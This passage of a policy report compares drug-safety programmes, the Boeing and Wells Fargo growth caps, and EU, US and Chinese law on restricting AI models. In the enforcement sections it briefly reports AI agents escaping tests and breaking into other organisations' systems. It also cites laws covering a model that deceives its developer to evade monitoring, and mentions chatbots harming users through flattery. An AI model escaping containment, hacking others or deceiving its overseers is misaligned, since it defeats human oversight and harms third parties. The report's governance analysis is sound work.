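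The restriction also reduced use. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported $98.1 million in Elevidys revenue for the second quarter of 2026. The company's total revenue fell 34% from a year earlier, which it attributed mainly to selling less Elevidys under the new label. Publicity about the deaths may also have discouraged families of patients who were still eligible.

Sarepta is now testing whether sirolimus, which suppresses the immune system, can make the treatment safer for patients who cannot walk. The patient organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026) announced in March that the trial was enrolling about 25 of these patients. Sarepta expects 12-week results for the full group in early 2027.

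Neither study is large enough to rule out a rare fatal reaction. If none of the 25 patients develops liver failure, the true risk could be as high as 11%. Even with no cases among 200 patients, it could be as high as 1.5%. The studies can still provide useful evidence by measuring liver enzymes, which rose sharply in both boys before they died. Raised enzymes are a more common warning sign, so a change in how often they occur would be much easier to detect than a change in deaths.

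### Studies of whether the programmes work

Tighter restrictions on isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, did not clearly reduce fetal exposure to it. Since 2006, a US programme called iPLEDGE has required women who could become pregnant to take monthly pregnancy tests and use contraception. Shin and colleagues (2011) compared iPLEDGE with the previous, less strict programme, using records from a large health system in California. They found 29 fetal exposures among 9,912 courses of treatment. The rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses under the old programme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

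Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) counted reports of pregnancies among isotretinoin users in the FDA's database. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006 and ranged from 218 to 310 each year after 2011. The fall could reflect safer use, but it could also reflect fewer users or less reporting, because the researchers did not know how many women took the drug each year and iPLEDGE itself may have changed how often people reported pregnancies.

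Programmes can also fail to keep a drug from unsuitable patients. Fast-acting fentanyl products, such as lozenges and sprays, treat sudden pain in cancer patients who already take opioids regularly. A normal dose can stop a person's breathing if their body is not used to opioids. From 2012 a REMS required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified and patients outside hospital to be enrolled.

Rollman and colleagues (2019) obtained almost 5,000 pages of FDA documents on this programme through a freedom of information request. Analyses of insurance claims in those documents indicated that between 35% and 55% of patients receiving the products were not opioid-tolerant. Claims can miss opioids that patients obtained in other ways, so the true share may have been lower. Still, the programme had certified prescribers without checking, for each prescription, the most important safety condition,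 which was that the patient already tolerated opioids. The FDA later required doctors to document each outpatient's opioid tolerance with every prescription.

A broader review by the inspector general of the US health department (2013) found that the FDA often could not tell whether its programmes worked. It examined 49 of the manufacturers' assessments, 23 of which lacked some of the information the FDA had requested. The FDA had judged that only seven of the 49 programmes were meeting all their goals. The other 42 may still have reduced harm, since a programme can do so without meeting every goal. But requiring assessments is not enough to show whether a programme works if manufacturers can submit incomplete ones.

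None of these studies randomly assigned doctors or regions to either a restricted programme or ordinary prescribing. Shin and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, but they compared two safety programmes with each other, so they could not measure how much harm either one prevented compared with having no programme.

### How much evidence the FDA needed

The evidence needed to link a harm to a drug depends on how often the harm occurs without the drug, which helps explain why the FDA acted on three brain infections in one case and on 42 combined trials in another. Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025), in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, explain that PML, the infection in the first case, typically affects people with weakened immune systems, such as those with HIV or certain blood cancers. Three cases in a few thousand people taking natalizumab were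 therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, so individual cases are weak evidence that a drug caused them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients would normally have a heart attack, and a drug raises that number to 29. Chance would produce a gap that large between two groups of 1,000 about a fifth of the time. Researchers would need several thousand patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, and more if they checked the results repeatedly without sequential testing.

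The same rule suits AI incidents. A model should almost never break out of a test environment, so one confirmed case can justify a restriction. A chatbot user's mental health crisis may have other causes, so an operator would need to compare rates among similar people before blaming the model. The operator could still impose a mild, temporary restriction in the meantime.

Severity also affects how much evidence is enough. The FDA has no fixed threshold, and must weigh how serious a drug's side effects are against how ill the patients are and how much the drug helps them. This flexibility let natalizumab return to the market despite a known risk of death. It also makes the FDA's decisions hard to predict, and two of them surprised Sarepta within ten days.

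### Why restrictions are slow to end

Rosiglitazone's restrictions lasted more than three years before the FDA announced their removal, and clozapine's REMS lasted almost ten. The drugs had very different risks, but in both cases the system made restrictions easier to keep than to end. If a patient dies after the FDA lifts a restriction, the death is visible and officials may take the blame, but patients who miss a useful treatment because of a restriction are much harder to identify.

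Scheduled reviews help only if they cover the harm caused by the restriction. The clozapine case suggests asking at every review what has happened to the people who lost access or never sought it. Dunn's 18-week proposal also suggests automatically relaxing the rules for users who have passed the most dangerous period. That works only where the risk falls with time. For natalizumab the risk rises, so the same policy would remove protection when patients needed it most.

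Companies can also have reasons to keep restrictions. Congress forbade manufacturers from using a REMS to obstruct generic competitors, and an AI developer could similarly cite safety to justify limiting access for customers who build rival products. An outside reviewer should therefore examine requests to keep a restriction as carefully as requests to lift one.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

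A drug's composition stays the same from year to year, so twenty years of clozapine data all concern the same drug. A company, however, may replace an AI model within months or change its instructions and tools overnight, and evidence that one version is safe may not apply to the next. If lifting a restriction on an AI model required years of data, the company would usually replace the model before there was enough.

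The FDA can also rely on doctors and pharmacists who know who each patient is. Most AI services have no such intermediaries, and one API account may serve a million people. A user registry for AI models would have to link each person to the product, as a prescription already does. The closest AI equivalent is a model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic supplied only to approved organisations, but the fentanyl programme shows that approving the user does not ensure that each use is appropriate.

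Drug trials provide another advantage because they compare similar people with and without the treatment and keep detailed records. Duke's team needed those records to re-examine RECORD. AI companies seldom run trials that measure harm to users, so after an incident there may be no comparison group to go back to.

The most important difference between restricted medicines and AI systems is who bears the risk. People with multiple sclerosis could decide that natalizumab's benefits were worth a small chance of a fatal infection, because both the benefits and the danger were mainly theirs. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack did not choose to take the risk. The attacker may also look for ways around the restriction, while the virus that causes the infection cannot. Experience with restricted medicines is therefore a better guide to harms that users risk for themselves, such as dependence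 on a chatbot, than to misuse against other people.

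## Production and growth caps at Boeing and Wells Fargo

After serious failures at Boeing and Wells Fargo, US regulators capped each company's growth but let its existing business continue. While a patient can weigh a drug's benefits against its dangers, passengers cannot check whether a factory fitted every bolt in an aircraft, and bank customers cannot see how the bank manages its staff. Both regulators thought the problem was how the company worked, which no single change could fix.

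### Boeing's limit of 38 aircraft a month

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The new aircraft was missing four key bolts, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. That was about the rate Boeing had been working towards before the accident, so the cap mainly blocked further growth.

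At first the cap hardly affected output. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that production fell well below 38 a month in 2024 because of investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing didn't reach the limit until the second quarter of 2025. If it could have built 42 a month from the start of July, the cap reduced output by about 14 aircraft before the FAA raised it in mid-October.

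The FAA could not wait for accidents to judge whether Boeing had fixed its production problems. Six months at the limit produces 228 aircraft. Even if none of them had a defect as serious as the missing bolts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3% by the rule of three. Boeing and the FAA therefore tracked more common signs of trouble. The safety plan Boeing gave the agency in May 2024 included measures of staff proficiency, parts shortages, hours of rework per aircraft, and jobs still unfinished when an aircraft left final assembly. These measures help only if the habits that cause rework also cause missing bolts, which is plausible in a factory.

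Boeing said it had followed safety guidelines and performance goals that it set with the FAA, according to Newsday. Neither the company nor the agency said what levels Boeing had to reach, so outsiders could not check whether it had reached them.

FAA inspectors reviewed Boeing's production lines extensively and verified that the company was ready before the agency raised the limit to 42 a month on 17 October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025). Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, had earlier said the process was going "as fast as we can reasonably move", according to AVweb's *FAA Holds Firm on Boeing 737 MAX Production Cap*. The agency approved 47 a month in May 2026, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026).

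The two steps raised the limit by 11% and 12%, far less than the jumps in a typical software rollout. A factory also needs time to reach a higher limit. In September 2026 Boeing was still struggling to hold production at 47 planes a month because it could not make wings fast enough (Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). Boeing hopes to reach 52 in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

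The FAA also controlled the airworthiness certificate that every aircraft needs before it can fly. After reviewing Boeing's production quality, it allowed the company to issue some of these certificates itself from 29 September 2025 (FAA, 2025). Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternate weeks. The FAA said its aim was to free inspectors to work on the production lines, but the arrangement also lets it compare Boeing's checks with its own. If aircraft from Boeing's weeks later had more defects than those from the FAA's weeks, the agency would know that Boeing's checks were weaker. The production cap allowed no such comparison because it applied every week.

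### Wells Fargo's frozen balance sheet

Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' knowledge, and reporters and officials had also uncovered abuses in its car-loan and mortgage businesses, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*. On 2 February 2018, the US Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the assets it held at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion.

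The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk, so a limit on growth addressed part of the cause. Under the limit, the bank could still accept deposits and make loans. It also agreed to replace four directors within the year.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set out the route to removing the cap:

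1. Within 60 days, the bank submits one plan to improve its board's oversight and another to improve how it manages compliance and operational risk (the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems).
2. The Federal Reserve accepts both plans in writing.
3. The bank puts the plans into practice.
4. Outside experts whom the Federal Reserve finds acceptable review the improvements.
5. The Federal Reserve confirms in writing that the review is satisfactory and that the bank has met every condition.

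The order also required a second outside review to judge whether the improvements worked and would last, but the cap could end without it. The bank had to report its progress every quarter, and the Federal Reserve could add restrictions if progress was too slow.

The limit applied to Wells Fargo's average assets over two consecutive quarters. If the bank averaged $1.93 trillion in one quarter, it could average $1.97 trillion in the next. A similar average would let an AI operator have a busy day without exceeding its cap. But an average would be a poor limit for harms that depend on peak volume, such as many driverless cars stalling at once.

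### The pandemic exemption

In April 2020 the US government began guaranteeing emergency loans to small businesses. Dodd Frank Update's *Fed allows Wells to expand lending past cap limits* (2020) reported that Wells Fargo stopped at $10 billion of these loans, citing its asset cap. Within days the Federal Reserve let the bank exclude these loans, and those from a second emergency programme, when calculating its assets. Federal Reserve (2020) describes the change as temporary and narrow, lasting only as long as the programmes did.

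The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* required Wells Fargo to give its processing fees from the small-business loans exempt from its growth cap to the US Treasury or to an approved non-profit that supported small businesses. The exemption therefore helped borrowers without weakening the bank's incentive to fix the problems that had led to the cap. A regulator could attach a similar condition to an allowlist by requiring an AI company to serve the exempt customers at cost.

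### Removal after seven years

The order had called for the first outside review by 30 September 2018, but the cap lasted until 30 May 2025. Officials examined the bank's repairs and the outside assessments, then assessed its governance and risk management themselves (Federal Reserve, 2025). According to the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order*, the San Francisco Reserve Bank and the head of supervision recommended the removal, and the Board of Governors made the decision.

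The Board removed the whole limit at once. By the end of 2025, the bank's assets had reached $2.15 trillion, about 10% above the old cap, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*. The Board ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after the second outside review and nine months after it lifted the cap (Federal Reserve, 2026).

| | Boeing | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
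| Trigger | One accident that exposed poor production quality | Years of harm to customers and weak risk management |
| Limit | 38 new aircraft a month | $1.95 trillion in total assets |
| Proof required | Performance goals and FAA inspections | Two plans in practice, an outside review and the Federal Reserve's own assessment |
| Release | 42 a month, then 47 | One narrow exemption, then complete removal |
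| Time | 21 months to the first increase, seven more to the second | Seven years and almost four months |

Each regulator set its cap at roughly the company's current or planned level rather than deriving it from an estimate of risk. Such a cap is easy to explain and hard for the company to call arbitrary, but nobody could say how much safer it was for Boeing to build 38 aircraft a month than 42.

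The Federal Reserve's conditions were more formal than the FAA's, and it published them the day it imposed the cap. But they covered whether Wells Fargo had improved its procedures and included no target for how many customers it harmed. Boeing's goals were closer to measures of defects, though the thresholds were not public.

### Whether the caps reduced harm

Total assets were a poor measure of the danger to Wells Fargo's customers. Staff had harmed ordinary households, whose accounts are usually small, but the bank could comply with the cap by shedding a few very large deposits. According to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*, it pushed out $15 billion from financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018 alone, enough to make room for three million household accounts of $5,000 each. Muccigrosso (2025) reported in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* that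 Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, had found that the bank favoured household and small retail deposits over large corporate ones. The cap may therefore have done little to reduce the number of people exposed to the bank's faults.

Regulators kept finding problems while the cap was in force. In 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted over deficiencies in how Wells Fargo treated borrowers who had trouble repaying (OCC's *Consent Order* (2021)). The US consumer finance regulator issued its own order in December 2022 (CFPB (2022)). These cases show that freezing the bank's size did not stop harm to customers. They do not prove that the bank was getting worse, because some of the conduct may have started before 2018 and closer supervision tends to uncover more faults.

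Boeing's cap had a better chance than Wells Fargo's of reducing harm directly. If workers make more mistakes when managers press them to build faster, a slower line lowers the failure rate as well as the number of aircraft. But nobody has published an estimate of this effect at Boeing, and the FAA increased its inspections at the same time, so the cap's contribution is unknown.

### Where the deposits went

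*Size-Based Regulation and Bank Fragility* (Ruan and Vij, 2025), the best study of either cap, concerns side effects. It examines what happened to the deposits that Wells Fargo gave up. Vij told Muccigrosso that the cap had caused the bank to lose 2.2% of all US bank deposits, and that many of them had gone to regional banks. The paper concludes that tighter regulation of large banks helped make smaller ones more fragile, a weakness that became visible when several regional banks failed in 2023.

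The cap displaced corporate deposits on a large scale from Wells Fargo, which had poor controls, to other banks, but this did not necessarily make the banking system safer. Corporate deposits often exceed the amount that the government insures, so their owners have good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. A regional bank that takes in many such deposits may become more vulnerable to a run. The study is still a working paper, and it measures the effect on other banks without estimating how much misconduct the cap prevented at Wells Fargo.

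### Caps as an incentive to repair

The stronger argument for both caps is that they gave the companies a reason to fix their problems quickly. A cap costs a company money until the regulator lifts it, whereas a one-time fine stays the same however long the fixes take.

A growth cap costs a company little at first, but the losses accelerate. Suppose a company would otherwise have grown by 4% of its original size each year. After *t* years, its total lost business is about 2*t*<sup>2</sup>% of one year's business, or 2% after the first year and 98% after the seventh. Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) estimated the total loss at about $4 billion by August 2020.

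That estimate assumes the bank would have grown as fast as the industry average, which the scandals might have prevented even without the cap. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* found that other large US banks grew by 18.5% to 141.8% over the period. Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo was spending billions on its overhaul, partly to get the cap lifted.

A cap gives a company no incentive to make repairs when the company has no wish to grow. More than five years into Wells Fargo's cap, its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said it was "not a material limitation" at the time because of trends in deposits and loan demand (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*). Boeing's production was also below its cap throughout the strike. A regulator that relies on a cap to motivate repairs should check whether the company is near the limit.

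Wells Fargo did not fix its problems quickly, even under a costly cap. When the Federal Reserve lifted the cap, Governor Michael Barr credited management, the board and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The bank was also under orders from other regulators, so nobody can separate the cap's effect from theirs. US regulators evidently still consider caps useful. In October 2024 the OCC capped TD Bank's US retail operations at $434 billion after money-laundering investigations, as Muccigrosso notes.

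### Freezing growth and cutting use

Both caps stopped growth but left existing aircraft flying and, apart from some large deposits, existing accounts open. Halving the use of an AI model takes service away from people who already depend on it, and both users and the company bear the full loss from the first day. California's cut to Cruise's fleet was closer to this than either cap was.

A closer AI equivalent would be to freeze total use at its current level. This would soon make a large difference for a fast-growing service. If use would otherwise double every year, it would be about 29% lower after six months than without the freeze. No current user would lose access as long as the operator turned away new users first and current users did not increase their demand. But a freeze would not reduce the harm that current use already causes, so it suits a company that is growing faster than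 it can improve its controls better than one whose model is already dangerous.

The freeze would also have to apply to all of the company's models combined. Wells Fargo's cap applied to the entire group, so the bank could not avoid it by launching a new product. An AI developer with a cap on only one model could move its customers to a successor within months, long before a review as slow as the Federal Reserve's was finished.

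## Who can order or promise a cap on an AI model

US regulators could cap Boeing's production and Wells Fargo's assets because both companies needed official approval to operate. Few governments have similar control over an AI model. The European Union's AI Act comes closest because it lets officials restrict a model already in use. State laws in California and New York focus on incident reporting, and China's rules allow officials to suspend a service. Otherwise, a cap depends on what the developer has promised.

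### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

The AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

Article 93 of the Act lists what the Commission may ask of a model's provider "where necessary and appropriate". According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request three kinds of measure:

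- steps to comply with the provider's legal duties
- measures to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU
- action to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model"

The last of these is the most severe, yet the article does not make it depend on an evaluation. The general EU principle of proportionality would still require the Commission to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

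A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large provider might find the fine cheaper than the cap. If it earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and a cap halves that, it would lose 10% of its total revenue while the cap lasts. After about three and a half months, the lost revenue would exceed the largest single fine.

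The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the law.

### The steps before a restriction

A case would normally go through several stages:

1. **Informal talks.** The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient.
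2. **Information.** The Commission requests documents about the model and its safeguards.
3. **Evaluation.** If the documents are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access through an API or to the source code.
4. **Structured dialogue.** The AI Office may discuss possible measures with the provider, which can offer commitments. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter.
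5. **Formal request.** The Commission requests a measure under Article 93.

Outsiders can also prompt the Commission to act. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office an alert by majority vote, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National authorities can ask the office to intervene, and companies that build products on a model can complain to it about the model's provider.

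This process could take too long for an emergency, but procedural rules that took effect in August 2026 added a faster route. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Such an order requires both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law. Prima facie means that the evidence is convincing at first sight, before a full investigation.

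Officials can use the emergency power before they finish an investigation, but they need signs of an infringement as well as a danger. The power therefore might not cover a provider that had followed every rule and was then surprised by a new failure.

A shortage of staff could also slow the Commission down. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

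### Whether "restrict" includes a volume cap

The Act does not define "restrict", and no court has had to interpret the word in Article 93. The argument that it covers a volume cap starts with the words listed alongside it, "withdraw" and "recall". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its supply on the market, and recalling one as having it returned, disabled or taken out of service. These definitions refer to systems, not models, but they suggest that "restrict" means something less than stopping supply altogether.

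"Making available on the market" means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A limit on the number of users or applications clearly restricts supply for use. A limit on queries per user is less certain to do so, because everyone can still obtain the model, only in smaller amounts.

The Act's purpose provides another argument. Its definition of systemic risk includes models' significant effect on the EU market "due to their reach". If a model is dangerous partly because so many people use it, capping the number of users addresses that danger directly.

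A provider could reply that product law usually controls whether a company may sell something, to whom and on what conditions, but not how much it may sell. The argument for including caps is stronger, but the Commission could avoid the dispute by asking for a cap as a measure to reduce risk after an evaluation, or by accepting one as a binding commitment. For example, a provider might promise not to add users until an independent test had confirmed that a repair worked.

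Any of these caps would probably apply only in the EU. A provider could comply by limiting European accounts while use elsewhere continued to grow. Such a cap might protect Europeans from a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence, but it would do little against a cyberattack launched from an account in another region.

Article 93 also sets no criterion for lifting a restriction. The procedural rules specify when the Commission may reopen a closed case, for instance if a provider breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly, but not what evidence would end a restriction.

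### The first cases concern models in testing

The Commission's first known investigation of this kind shows another limit of the law. In October 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

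Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have doubted that the law extends that far.

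A market restriction would not help with an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's internal tests. The Commission would need to require better safeguards for such tests.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The law left Article 93 unchanged but gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, not the models inside them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) puts the office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and of AI systems inside very large online platforms, which would include Grok on X.

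If the office finds such a system breaks the Act, it can order the company to correct the problem within a reasonable period. It can also use the powers of national product-safety authorities. Under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, these powers include setting conditions a company must meet before supplying a product. A limit on users could be one of these conditions, although nobody has tested this either.

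Unlike Article 93, the new powers let the office impose a penalty for every day a company disobeys, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. In the earlier example, the maximum penalty would cancel half of what the provider saved by ignoring the cap. The new powers also require the office to publish its decisions, including their main content, so outsiders would learn what a company had to do.

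The third difference is how a restriction might end. A company can offer binding commitments, and the office may reopen the case at the company's request if the facts have changed materially. A company that had accepted a cap could therefore repair its system and ask for a review. The law leaves the office to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Access and incidents in the Code of Practice

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

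The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, is more specific about access than the Act. Signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are no longer acceptable, and restricting it can include changing its licence or adding usage restrictions. This supports the broad reading of "restrict" in Article 93, although the Code cannot determine what the Act means. The Code also suggests releasing a model in stages, first to vetted users and then to more people as monitoring results come in.

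The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the Code sets the deadlines for a first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline after the provider learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

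Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. These deadlines apply only to reports, so a company could report a death on the tenth day and leave the model at full volume throughout, unless it had concluded that the risk was unacceptable.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

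Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law therefore covers some near misses, but it would not normally cover a chatbot that harms users through flattery.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators first passed would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators agreed to remove that prohibition.

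Neither law gives an official the power to cap, restrict or withdraw a model. California can order a company to reduce its fleet of driverless cars, but it cannot use SB 53 to make a developer reduce the number of people using a faulty model. Under SB 53, the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 can still make a company's promise enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they fail to follow it. If a developer's framework included a promise to halve use within a day of a certain kind of incident, breaking that promise could be a violation. This also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

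At the federal level, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter system in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have required developers to join a government testing programme before releasing an advanced model, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill would have controlled release more than volume. Even without such a law, the government issued an order on foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026.

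### China's rules on suspending services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must take measures such as warning the user, limiting the functions available to them, or suspending their access.

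Officials can order a provider to correct a violation. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The measures also include restrictions on individual users, but no explicit cap on total use. They are designed mainly to control illegal content, so they are less suited to accidents involving AI agents.

| | First report of an incident | Official power over a model or service in use |
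|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None under SB 53 |
| New York | 72 hours, from 2027 | None under the RAISE Act |
| China | Promptly, for illegal content | Suspension of the service |

### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the Californian law and the EU Code. It describes a plan for safety incidents, which the company may discover through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators or the press. Response teams investigate the cause and "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents".

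OpenAI's framework does not specify when the company would reduce access to a released model, by how much, or under what conditions it would restore access. The only rate limit it mentions applies to employees' access to unreleased models. Because this document is also OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, California would have little to enforce if the company decided against a cap.

When OpenAI approves a model, it records why the remaining risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. It also plans to update its risk report to the EU after a serious incident, or if changes in how people use the model materially increase the risk. OpenAI could turn each of these conditions into a trigger by adding a measurement and a required response.

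The framework assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one for the United States and one for the EU. It refers to OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework for details of who makes deployment decisions. In the 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more specific in its 2025 version, which the company has since rewritten. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for a dangerous subject. If these were not enough, Anthropic would replace the whole model with a less capable one until the required safeguards were ready.

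That policy had a trigger, named decision-makers and a condition for restoring access. But the trigger was the model's capabilities, not the number or severity of incidents, and the response was to restrict the model's scope or withdraw it. The policy did not include the intermediate step of reducing the number of users.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focused on the decision to release a model. A governance body had to approve the evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities was safe enough for general release, and the company would review that evidence afterwards. The framework set no numerical limit on use after an incident and no test for lifting such a limit.

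### Contracts and dependent customers

Even a developer that wants to impose a cap may have promised its customers uninterrupted service. Suppose a contract guarantees that 99.9% of requests will succeed each month. If traffic is steady and a cap rejects half of all requests, the developer will break this guarantee within 90 minutes. It may then owe refunds, and customers may be able to cancel.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write restrictions into their contracts as "allowable actions" and to make sure customers expect them. A useful clause would specify which kinds of incident allow a cap, exclude the resulting errors from the uptime guarantee, and state which customers keep priority. It should also require customers to pass these terms on to their own users. Otherwise, a hospital might depend on an app whose maker knows a cap is possible but has never told the hospital.

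Contracts can protect a developer from claims, but they do not protect people who need the service. In some industries, losing access to a model could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to grow as more people use AI models for more sensitive work. They warn that shareholders, and possibly regulators, may then oppose restrictions.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend using the narrowest restriction that works and preparing fallbacks for essential customers, who can be hard to identify when they use the model through another company's app. They suggest that developers may need identity checks and agreements to share data about these indirect users. Such checks can reduce privacy, so a developer could instead ask each business customer to declare any safety-critical use in advance.

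### Competition and antitrust law

A developer that caps its model may lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues propose reducing this disadvantage through regulation, industry standards or financial incentives. They also suggest making some restrictions automatic when a model crosses a threshold set in advance. Managers would find an automatic rule harder to abandon when sales are at risk, and a shared standard would impose the same rule on competitors.

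A shared standard does not require every company to cut use after one company's accident. If the fault is specific to one model, moving customers to a safer rival may reduce harm. A wider restriction makes sense when several models share the flaw, such as when the same attack defeats all their safeguards.

Developers could break competition law by agreeing among themselves to cut use. An agreement between competitors to limit output can violate the US Sherman Act, and the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that limit or control production. A genuine safety purpose might help the companies defend the agreement, but they could not count on it, especially if the cap also raised prices or kept out new competitors.

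Companies have safer ways to coordinate. They can tell one another about an attack or a technical fault without discussing prices, customers or how much each will restrict its service, and then decide independently how to respond. They can also help an open standards body define incidents and tests. O'Brien and colleagues favour this kind of cooperation among developers, regulators and standards bodies, provided it stays within the law.

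If all developers need to cut use at the same time, a regulator with the legal power to order the cut is better than a private agreement. The EU may have this power for models on its market, although the Commission would have to apply Article 93 to each provider separately. In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act grants an equivalent power, so developers there would need legal advice before an incident.

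## Triggers, evidence thresholds and reversal criteria for frontier models

Current laws and company policies give little guidance on when a developer should cut a model's use or what should end the cut. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks. Only seven contain binding rules on stopping a system or service, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to throttle a model after a serious incident. It sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for lifting it.

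A workable design therefore has to combine proposals for incident response with lessons from other industries. Rules below without a named source are inferred from the precedents in earlier sections, and their numbers are illustrative.

### What should start a restriction

Five kinds of event could serve as triggers:

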